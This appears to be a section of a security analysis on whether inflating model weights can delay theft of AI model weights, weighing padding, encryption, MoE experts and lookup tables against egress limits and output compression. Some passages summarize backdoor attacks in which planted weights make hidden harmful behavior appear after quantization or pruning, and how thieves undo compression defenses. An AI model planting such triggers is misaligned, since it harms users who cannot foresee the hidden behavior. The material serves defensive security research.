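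The copies' outgoing weights can differ. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) explains that only their sum matters, because the copies always produce the same result. For instance, 3 and −2.2 would work as well as 0.4 and 0.4. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) describes added neurons that cancel each other out. For example, two neurons with identical random incoming weights and outgoing weights of 0.7 and −0.7 contribute nothing together. Deleting only one would change the output, so a pruning method that scores weights individually might keep both.

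A search for neurons with identical incoming weights finds all of this padding. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) gives an algorithm that reduces a simple network with one hidden layer to the smallest one that computes the same function. The algorithm merges matching neurons by adding their outgoing weights, then drops any merged neuron whose total is zero. For h neurons, this takes time proportional to h log h, about as long as sorting a list. Doubling a model with exact copies of its neurons therefore gives an inflation factor k of 2 but a net size gain G of 1.

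Adding slightly different noise to each copy would defeat a search for exact matches. Farrugia-Roberts proved that finding the smallest network within a given distance of a noisy one is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But a thief doesn't need the smallest network and could use a simple procedure that groups similar neurons. For a layer of h neurons, this takes at most about h² comparisons, or 10 billion when h is 100,000, which is quick on modern hardware. The procedure may not compress the network as far as possible, especially if a developer designs the padding to evade it.

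The noise also has to stay small, or the copies will no longer add up to the original neuron. The developer could instead keep training the copies until they do different things. They would then no longer be padding, and the gain would depend on how much they had learned.

### Redundancy and density

To resist compression, a model needs to be dense, with each weight holding information that no other weight does. If many weights repeat the same information, the model can lose some of them without much harm, so a thief can prune it more easily and doesn't need to take every weight.

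Suppose a model replaces each 4-bit weight with the average of ten weights. A thief who recognizes this can store just the average, so G is 1. A thief who keeps all ten weights can still store each in 1 bit, because the average of ten 1-bit weights can take 11 values, almost as many as the 16 values of a 4-bit weight. This takes 10 bits instead of 4, so G is only 2.5 even though the model has ten times as many parameters.

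Franco, Monteagudo-Lago and colleagues used this effect to improve compression in *Improving Quantization with Post-Training Model Expansion* (2025). They enlarged one type of layer in trained Llama models without changing what it computed, then quantized the models to 4 bits. The extra weights gave the quantizer more ways to make its errors cancel. Adding 5% more parameters lowered the perplexity of a quantized 1-billion-parameter model from 14.00 to 13.56, compared with 8.75 before quantization. Enlarging the model further did not improve this result. The experiment also quantized the numbers passed between layers, which a thief would not need to do, but it shows that padding can lower the number of bits each parameter needs.

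Neural networks often develop redundancy on their own. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) cites findings that wide networks form groups of nearly identical neurons, and that dropping neurons at random from the middle layers hardly lowers accuracy. In *Shannon observables* (2025), a network learning to recognize handwritten digits represented each digit in more and more of its neurons. These networks are much simpler than large language models, but an inflated model could well develop the same kind of redundancy.

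Training a model to withstand the loss of neurons can increase its redundancy. Dropout switches off random neurons during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. *RED* (2021) applied dropout to the last layer of an image classifier and could then remove more of the parameters by merging similar neurons. *Learning Sparse Networks Using Targeted Dropout* (Gomez, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) switched off the weights or neurons that a pruning method would be likely to remove, to make the network easier to prune.

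A developer could try to spread the same information across more weights without repeating it, so that losing any weight would damage the model. But each weight would then hold less information, so this would help only if practical compression methods left the model much larger than the theoretical minimum.

### Penalizing correlations

Brown and colleagues tried to make weights harder to compress by removing patterns from them. If two rows of a weight matrix tend to rise and fall together, a compressor can use one to predict the other. They therefore added a penalty to the training loss:

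penalty = sum of Σᵢⱼ² over all pairs of different rows i and j

Here Σᵢⱼ is the covariance of the two rows, which is large when their weights rise and fall together. Minimizing the penalty makes the rows less correlated, while the ordinary loss preserves the model's performance.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 million tokens with this penalty and reported that the cost of compressing it rose by 3% to 10%. The increase was noisy, but largest and most consistent at low bits per parameter.

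If the 3% to 10% increase is in the file size needed for a given error, the bits per parameter, b, rise by that much while the number of parameters stays the same. The net size gain is then 1.03 to 1.10, which would add about two to six hours to a copying time of two and a half days. If the increase is instead in the error at a given file size, the net size gain is probably smaller. For weights that look random, 0.07 extra bits per parameter would offset a 10% larger error.

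The evidence for even this gain is limited. Brown and colleagues measured the error in the weights but did not test how well the compressed model worked. They also compared the fine-tuned model with the original, so part of the difference could come from the extra training.

A stronger penalty probably wouldn't make the weights much harder to compress this way. As *QTIP* notes, ordinary weights already look roughly like independent draws from a bell curve after a random rotation. No distribution with the same average squared size is harder to compress, so removing the remaining correlations can't help much.

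The penalty also doesn't make added neurons useful. A row of zeros has no covariance with any other row, so training could lower the penalty by shrinking the added rows to zero, and a thief could then delete them. A matrix with 4,096 columns can have at most 4,095 non-constant rows that are all uncorrelated with one another. If a developer widens a layer to 40,960 rows, most of them must be correlated with others or contain nothing useful.

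### Filling the extra parameters

A more direct way to increase density is to give the model more to learn. Kumar and colleagues' formula suggests that a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the training data stays ten times as large after quantization, at least if the thief wants all of its capability. But the longer training is expensive and makes the model more attractive to steal.

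A developer could instead fill the spare parameters with random text. Nine trillion extra parameters could memorize about 4 terabytes of it at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. No compression method could remove this text without losing information. But a thief has no use for random text, so losing it would matter only if the model lost useful abilities along with it.

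Filling a model's spare capacity with random text might make compression damage its useful abilities, because the same weights may store both. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models filled to capacity kept only about a third of their knowledge after their weights were rounded to 4 bits, so full models may be unusually sensitive to quantization. However, a thief could restore the useful abilities by training the compressed model on ordinary text, without recovering the random text. Storing random text could also take a lot of training, since the models in those experiments had to see each fact many times. Without an experiment on a model filled this way, it's hard to say whether the useful abilities would survive compression.

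### Weights that disrupt quantizers

Extreme weights are a more efficient way to disrupt quantization, because a single one makes the grid coarser for its whole group. *ReQOR* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this effect. The attacker trains one part of a model to suppress harmful behavior that the rest has learned, and plants very large weights in that part. When a user quantizes the model, the other weights in the affected groups round to zero, so that part stops working and the harmful behavior appears. The researchers tested the attack on models with 3 billion to 7 billion parameters, in one 8-bit format and two 4-bit formats.

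A developer could use a similar trick to make a whole model fail under simple quantization, for example by multiplying one of a layer's outputs by 1,000 and dividing the weights that receive it by 1,000. The model still computes the same thing, but those weights are tiny compared with their neighbors. Quantizing them on the same grid as their neighbors rounds them to zero, even though they multiply very large inputs.

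The thief can undo this just as easily. Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, surveys methods that change the weights' coordinates before rounding them. For a layer with inputs X and weights W, they rely on the identity

X Wᵀ = (X Tᵀ)(W T⁻¹)ᵀ

where T is any change of coordinates that can be reversed. If T rescales individual inputs, it can restore the weights that the developer shrank. If T is a rotation, it can spread a single large weight over many others.

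For example, a row might have 4,096 weights, most about 0.01 in size and one of 0.64. A 4-bit grid over the whole row would have steps of about 0.045, so nearly all the ordinary weights would round to one of two levels. A standard rotation, the Hadamard transform, spreads the large weight across the row, so that it adds 0.01 or −0.01 to each of the 4,096 rotated weights. The largest rotated weight is then about 0.05, so the grid can be almost seven times finer. The thief can reverse the rotation after moving the file.

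In general, a row of d weights can have a largest weight about √d times the typical size. A random rotation reduces that ratio to around √(log d), according to Jokar. Rotations also help with outliers that arise in ordinary training. Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman (2025), in *OptRot*, chose rotations that minimized the sum of the weights' fourth powers, which penalizes large weights especially heavily. They then quantized the models to 4 bits with GPTQ. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text:

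| Model | Uncompressed | 4 bits, no rotation | 4 bits with OptRot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.76 | 13.86 | 10.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.24 | 7.47 | 6.64 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.62 | 39.25 | 17.50 |

Rotation removed about two thirds of the damage in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and nearly all of it in the Qwen model. *ICQuant* (2025) reports that rotation greatly narrows the range of weights with extreme outliers but has almost no effect on weights that already follow a bell curve. Deliberately planted outliers are therefore the kind of problem rotation handles best.

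A thief could also store the large weights separately. Storing one 16-bit value and its 12-bit position for every 4,096 weights adds less than 0.01 bits per weight. Companies that serve models mostly avoid this because it slows down the calculations, but the slowdown doesn't matter to a thief.

Jokar's main argument suggests that a developer can't make a model resist compression by changing the distribution of its weights. Quantizers with a shared grid work best when all the weights are of similar size, while methods that can give some values more bits than others work best when a few values are much larger than the rest. A thief can choose either, so extreme weights give the developer little protection against someone who expects them.

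Other schemes repeatedly change the coordinates in which the weights are stored. These changes don't alter the model's function, and Choi writes in *Secret Coordinates* that they "break locality, not rank". They therefore add no information that a full copy would have to include.

### Resisting pruning and distillation

Pruning can also trigger planted behavior. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) describes an attack that first gives a model harmful behavior, then retrains about 5% of its weights to hide it. The attacker chooses weights that pruning methods are likely to delete, so the behavior returns when someone prunes the model.

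A defender could likewise make useful abilities depend on weights that a particular pruning method would remove. This would harm a thief who used that method, but quantization keeps those weights, and in dense models it usually preserves more ability than pruning does. Recovery training might also repair the damage. The attack works well against unsuspecting users, but that is little evidence that the same approach would stop a thief who can try several methods.

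Work on resisting distillation mostly addresses a different threat, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer correctly while making its predictions differ from those of a small model. The Gemma model's score on one set of math problems barely changed, but the score of a 4-billion-parameter model trained to imitate it fell from 41.3% to 16.5%.

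These defenses against distillation may be weaker than they look. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) notes that most studies assume an attacker who trains on the model's answers unaltered. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested an existing defense and found that just deleting repetitive passages from the answers made the imitating model significantly more accurate. A thief can also shrink stolen weights by quantizing them, which does not require training one model to imitate another, so resistance to distillation does not make the stolen file any larger.

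### Encryption and all-or-nothing encoding

Encryption can make a partial copy worthless without adding information to the model. Normally, someone who copies half a file gets half the weights, which can be valuable. For example, Kimi-K2.5 kept 98% of its average score on a set of fairly easy tests after losing half its experts, although those were the experts REAP had ranked least important.

An all-or-nothing encoding makes the entire file necessary to read any of it. One version works as follows:

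1. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key.
2. A hash function calculates a short fingerprint of the whole encrypted file. Changing any part of the file changes the fingerprint unpredictably.
3. The developer combines the key with the fingerprint and adds the result to the end of the file.

Recovering the key requires a fingerprint calculated from the complete file. Anyone with the whole file can recalculate the fingerprint and decrypt the weights, but someone with 99% of it can't read even the part they have. The encoding adds only about 32 bytes to a 2-terabyte file, because it changes how the parts depend on one another without adding information to the model.

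An all-or-nothing encoding would help if a developer interrupted a theft partway through. But decoding it requires no secret key, so an intruder with the complete file could decode it inside the data center, compress the weights and copy out the smaller version. The compressed size S would be the same as without the encoding.

Ordinary encryption with a secret key prevents a thief from compressing the weights, as long as the thief can't get the key or the decrypted weights. Encrypted data looks random, so the thief has to move all 2 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model instead of a compressed 250 gigabytes. This eightfold difference requires no extra parameters, and the stolen file is useless without the key.

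However, the servers that run the model have to decrypt its weights. Brown and colleagues assume an intruder who already has access to the unencrypted weights, and neither type of encoding makes the file larger for such an intruder.

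## What does inflation cost, and how much delay does it buy?

Unlike encryption, inflation can slow an intruder who already has the unencrypted weights, if the added parameters survive compression. The developer pays for all the added parameters, even those that compression removes. This costs much more for a dense model than for an MoE model, which leaves most of them idle.

### Dense models

By the rule of thumb used earlier, training a dense model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and running it takes about 2N per token. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) gives the peak speed of NVIDIA's B200 accelerator as 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. The times in the table are based on the assumption that the developer has 100,000 B200s and gets 40% of that speed from them.

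| Model | Training tokens | Training operations | Training time | Operations per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 15 days | 2 trillion |
| 10 trillion, same data | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 154 days | 20 trillion |
| 10 trillion, ten times the data | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 4.2 years | 20 trillion |

Training happens once, but the extra computation per token continues for as long as the model is in service. If a model processes ten times as many tokens in use as it did in training, using it takes 20ND operations, more than three times as many as training it. A developer could avoid most of the extra training by padding a finished model with copies of its neurons, but serving it would still take ten times as much computation, and a thief could easily remove the copies.

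A larger model usually performs better, so only the part of the added cost beyond what the developer would have spent anyway is a security expense. The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of the split. With its original constants, giving the trillion-parameter model ten times as many parameters and no new data lowers the predicted loss by 0.018 nats. A model with 1.8 trillion parameters and 37 trillion training tokens would reach the same loss with 3.4 times the original training compute, instead of ten times. So about a third of the enlarged model's training budget goes toward capability, and the rest only makes the file larger.

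Serving is even less efficient, since the 1.8-trillion-parameter model would need less than a fifth as much computation per token. These proportions are only approximate, because all these models are far larger than the ones used to derive the formula.

The cost per token is also why commercial developers often prefer smaller models. In the 2024 Redwood Research post, Greenblatt cited GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had probably trained on far more text than Chinchilla scaling recommends so that it could be smaller and cheaper to run. A dense model inflated tenfold would be slower, or would need many more accelerators to reach the same speed, and customers would get little in return.

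### Adding experts

In an MoE model, N in both estimates is the number of active parameters. If Mistral added experts to Mistral Large 4 to increase it from 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, and the model still used 49 billion per token, the number of operations would barely change.

Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon trained about 150 MoE models with up to 79 billion parameters. They fitted a formula that predicts the loss from the total number of parameters, the share that is inactive for each token, the amount of training text and the size of the experts. For a fixed number of training operations, the predicted loss kept falling as the inactive share rose to about 98.5%, the limit of their data. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), an earlier paper on scaling laws for MoE models, found the same trend. A developer who considered only training operations would therefore have reason to keep adding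 experts.

Real hardware takes longer to do the same number of operations when a model has more experts, for two main reasons. The first is that accelerators are efficient only when they multiply large tables of numbers, and each expert gets a smaller share of the work:

tokens per expert = tokens in the batch × experts used per token / experts in the layer

When a model processes 8,192 tokens at a time and routes each to eight of 384 experts, each expert processes an average of about 171 tokens. Increasing the number of experts to 3,840 reduces that average to about 17.

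The second reason is that the experts are spread over many accelerators, so each token's activations have to be sent to the ones that hold its experts and back. In Sarkar and colleagues' tests, spreading experts over the eight accelerators in one server helped, but spreading them over several servers slowed training.

For a cluster of 512 accelerators, they estimated that the sparsest model would take 1.70 times as long per operation as the least sparse one. For a fixed cluster and a fixed number of days, the best design left between about 91.5% and 96.3% of parameters inactive. Mistral Large 4, at 95.1%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 96.3%, are already in this range. Inflating either of them tenfold would push its inactive share far past the economic optimum.

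Even so, the slowdown can be small. Two of the models that Sarkar and colleagues trained as a final check are almost a direct test of inflation. Both had 40 layers, experts of the same relative size and 8.5 billion active parameters, but one had 32 experts per layer and 66 billion parameters in total, while the other had 128 experts per layer and 250 billion. The larger model trained at 92% of the smaller one's speed, though the team had estimated only 64%. Its file was almost four times as large, but training took less than a tenth longer. It was also one of the two best of the four models they trained.

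A tenfold inflation at the scale of Mistral Large 4 would probably not make the model much better, though. Applying Sarkar and colleagues' formula, with experts a quarter as wide as an ordinary layer and no extra training text, gives these changes in loss:

| Total parameters | Active parameters | Inactive share | Change in predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 49 billion | 95.1% | – |
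| 3.3 trillion | 49 billion | 98.5% | −0.007 nats |
| 10 trillion | 49 billion | 99.5% | +0.002 nats |

The benefit of more parameters and the penalty for leaving more of them idle almost cancel out. The calculation extrapolates far beyond the models the formula was based on, especially in the last row, so it can't show whether the loss would rise or fall. It does suggest that nearly all the spending on added experts would be for security, though it would be far less than for inflating a dense model.

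The effect on training stability is harder to estimate. A router can start sending most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others undertrained and can make the loss jump. Sarkar and colleagues had to modify an existing method to prevent this. At each step, they adjusted the router's scores in favor of underused experts and added some randomness so that experts just below the cutoff were also trained. With ten times as many experts, each would receive on average a tenth as many tokens over the whole run, so keeping them all in use would presumably be harder.

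### Memory

All the experts have to be in memory, even those the current token doesn't use. Sarkar and colleagues count 179 gigabytes of usable memory on a B200. The table shows the minimum number of B200s needed to hold the model, with no room for working data. For training, the table uses the estimate of 12 bytes per parameter from Sukthanker and colleagues' quantization work.

| | 1 trillion parameters | 10 trillion parameters |
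|---|---|---|
| Serving at 4 bits | 3 | 28 |
| Serving at 16 bits | 12 | 112 |
| Training | 68 | 671 |

A developer that trains on tens of thousands of accelerators can easily find 671. For serving, the table gives the minimum for one running copy. A busy public service needs hundreds or thousands of accelerators anyway, so it can spread each copy over more of them and run fewer copies. The burden is heavier for a model with few users, such as one a lab keeps for its own research, because many of the accelerators would mainly store idle experts.

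Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast and in short supply. The research firm TrendForce expects the newest type, HBM4, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). That is $24 to $44 per gigabyte. Inflating a trillion-parameter model tenfold at 16 bits adds 18 terabytes, so the memory for each running copy would cost about $430,000 to $790,000 more. At 4 bits, the added cost would be a quarter of that.

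These sums are small for a leading developer, but they understate the real cost. HBM comes built into accelerators, so the developer has to buy or rent about 100 more B200s for each 16-bit copy, or take them from other work. Industry sources cited in Han (2026), *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, also expect the price of HBM to more than double in 2027. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage will take up 68% of the major cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, up from 47% in 2026.

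### Tables in ordinary memory

Lookup tables avoid most of the need for HBM. The rows a model needs from a lookup table depend only on the text, so the server can fetch them from its ordinary memory while the accelerator works on earlier layers. An MoE model, by contrast, can select its experts only after it has partly processed a token.

DeepSeek tested this in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* by adding a 100-billion-parameter table to two small dense models. With the whole table in ordinary memory, speed fell from 9,032 to 8,858 tokens a second for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 6,316 to 6,140, or 2.8%, for the 8-billion-parameter model. The table made the smaller model's file 26 times as large and the larger model's file 13.5 times as large. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) also describes such tables as adding capacity with almost no computation per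 token.

The added parameters can also improve the model. When DeepSeek attached increasingly large tables to a 3-billion-parameter MoE model, adding up to about 13 billion parameters, the loss fell steadily. During training, however, the tables were still in the accelerators' memory, because training updates the rows as well as reading them.

*The COUNT* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, 2026) avoids that problem with a table that needs no training. The table records which tokens most often follow each short phrase in a large text collection, and the model uses those counts as an additional input. The largest table takes up 797 gigabytes of ordinary memory, while the largest model it was attached to has about a billion parameters, or 2 gigabytes at 16 bits. Across models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, adding the tables improved the loss by the same amount as training with 46% to 89% more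 compute. On test tasks, the gain was equivalent to 6% to 56% more compute.

Adding a table of counts is about the cheapest way for a developer to make a model's files 400 times as large, but it would give almost no protection. After training, Magnusson and colleagues replaced the table with versions less than a tenth the size, and the model still did better than one without a table. They also released their counts. Even if a developer kept its counts secret, a thief could make a substitute from public text, because the model accepts a different table without retraining. Magnusson and colleagues showed this by mixing in tables made from mathematical, medical and legal text.

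Trained tables are harder to replace, but they compress very well, as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash showed. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) is about storing such tables at 2 bits per parameter. Ordinary memory is also no longer especially cheap. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers* reports that revenue from DRAM, the chips used for it, rose 369% in a year while shipments grew by only about 4%. This implies the average price more than quadrupled.

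### What the thief has to pay

A thief also has to run the stolen model. At 2 bits per parameter, the original trillion-parameter model fits on two B200 GPUs, while a version inflated to 10 trillion parameters needs 14. If the model is dense, each token takes ten times as much computation. Recovery training would also need ten times as many accelerators.

Those requirements might stop a small group from making much use of the weights, but a government or a large company could meet them, and the security measures discussed here are mostly aimed at such attackers. If the thief can prune the enlarged model back to its original size, running it also takes no more hardware than running the original.

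### The delay

Take the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model that compresses to 250 gigabytes, but suppose that the thief can use only 5 gigabytes a day instead of 100. Copying the model then takes 50 days, and copying an inflated version takes

T = 50 × G days, where G = k × (b after / 2)

The table compares a tenfold inflation with cutting the rate to a tenth.

| Change | b after | File to copy | G | Rate per day | Copying time | Cost for a dense model | Cost for an MoE model |
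|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 250 GB | 1 | 5 GB | 50 days | – | – |
| k = 10 | 2 | 2.5 TB | 10 | 5 GB | 500 days | 10× training (100× with ten times the data), 10× serving | Similar computation but slower, 10× memory |
| k = 10 | 1 | 1.25 TB | 5 | 5 GB | 250 days | The same | The same |
| k = 10 | 0.2 | 250 GB | 1 | 5 GB | 50 days | The same | The same |
| Rate cut to a tenth | 2 | 250 GB | 1 | 0.5 GB | 500 days | Less outgoing traffic | Less outgoing traffic |

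For a dense model trained on the same data, the inflation takes about 14 million additional B200-days of training. If G is 10, this adds 450 days of delay, or about 31,000 B200-days of training per day of delay. If G is 5, it adds 200 days, at 69,000 B200-days each, and if G is 1, it adds none.

The developer must commit to this spending without knowing G, and a better compression method could lower G after the model is finished. By contrast, the developer controls the egress limit, can measure whether it works, and can tighten it at any time, including for models it has already trained.

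The value of the extra days depends on how soon the developer would notice the theft. If that might take 100 days, a G of 2 would just about suffice. A delay of 500 days could be valuable even if nobody noticed the theft, because the thief's model would be more than a year old by the time the copy was complete.

### Sending less data

To cut the rate tenfold and still serve its users, a developer has to keep more data inside or compress what it sends out. For example, Greenblatt suggested that researchers who use the model heavily could work on a network next to the data center, with its own upload limit, so that most of their results never have to leave.

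*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, April 2026) measured how far text written by language models can be compressed. Each ratio below is the compressed size divided by the size of the text when each token is stored as a plain number, so 0.1 means a tenth of the size. The first four rows come from real conversations with chatbots, the next two from competition mathematics, and the last from eight sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming.

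| Method | Compression ratio | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| gzip, an ordinary compression program | 0.77 | The exact text |
| Predictions of a 7-billion-parameter model | 0.18 | The exact text |
| The same model with an adapter chosen from the user's prompt | 0.10 | The exact text |
| The same model with the correct adapter for the topic | 0.09 | The exact text |
| Shortest of ten answers | 0.063 | A normal answer |
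| Shortest of ten concise rewrites | 0.034 | A much shorter answer |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.0006 to 0.0037 | A smaller model's answer |

Yes-or-no answers save by far the most data. A small model, Claude Haiku, drafts an answer and writes ten questions about the draft, such as whether a particular step is correct. A large model, Claude Opus, answers each question with yes or no, and Haiku revises the draft. The large model's servers can run an identical copy of Haiku to reproduce the questions, so only ten bits have to leave the data center. A billion such exchanges a day would send out 1.25 gigabytes.

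Rinberg and colleagues tested Haiku on problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not. After asking Opus ten questions, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of these problems on the easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. But much of this improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. On grade-school mathematics, Haiku solved 19% when it answered its own questions and 23% when Opus answered them. On competition mathematics, it did better without Opus (11% compared with 7%). Opus could also see the correct solutions while it answered, which it couldn't do in real use. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains.

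For now, ten bits are a poor substitute for an answer from the large model. All the problems had checkable answers, so the results may not carry over to writing or advice.

Exact compression is less dramatic but more useful. With the adapter chosen automatically, it reduces the data tenfold, the reduction used in the table of delays. In the test, it reached about 1.5 bits per token, well above the 0.1 Greenblatt had hoped for. Suppose 100 million people each receive 1,000 tokens a day. At 15 bits per token, the service has to send about 190 gigabytes a day, and a thief using all of that traffic could take the 250-gigabyte file in less than a day and a half. At 1.5 bits, the service sends 19 gigabytes a day, and the theft takes 13 days. Even with this compression, a limit of 5 gigabytes a day would be too tight for a large public service, though it might suit an internal model. Greenblatt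 expects that a thief could use only a small part of the customers' traffic without being noticed, so the theft would take longer.

This kind of compression also takes far less computation than inflating a dense model. The 7-billion-parameter model has to process each token twice, once on each side of the boundary, which takes about 28 billion operations. That adds 1.4% to the computation needed to serve a dense trillion-parameter model, whereas inflating the model tenfold adds 900%. For an MoE model with 49 billion active parameters, compression adds about 29%.

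The main technical obstacle is that both sides have to calculate exactly the same predictions. Slight differences in hardware or rounding can make the rest of a message unreadable. Rinberg and colleagues propose encoding the text in separate blocks, so that an error spoils only one of them, but they consider the problem unsolved. The yes-or-no method also fails if the two copies of Haiku generate different questions.

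They argue that compression favors the defender because weights "are generally more difficult to compress than text", but they don't measure this. The advantage depends on what users will accept. Quantizing 16-bit weights to 2 bits gives a compression ratio of 0.125, not much worse than exact compression of text. If users accept concise rewrites, the ratio for text falls to 0.034. To match that, weights would have to shrink to about half a bit per parameter. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, compression to nearly that level clearly damaged the smaller model.
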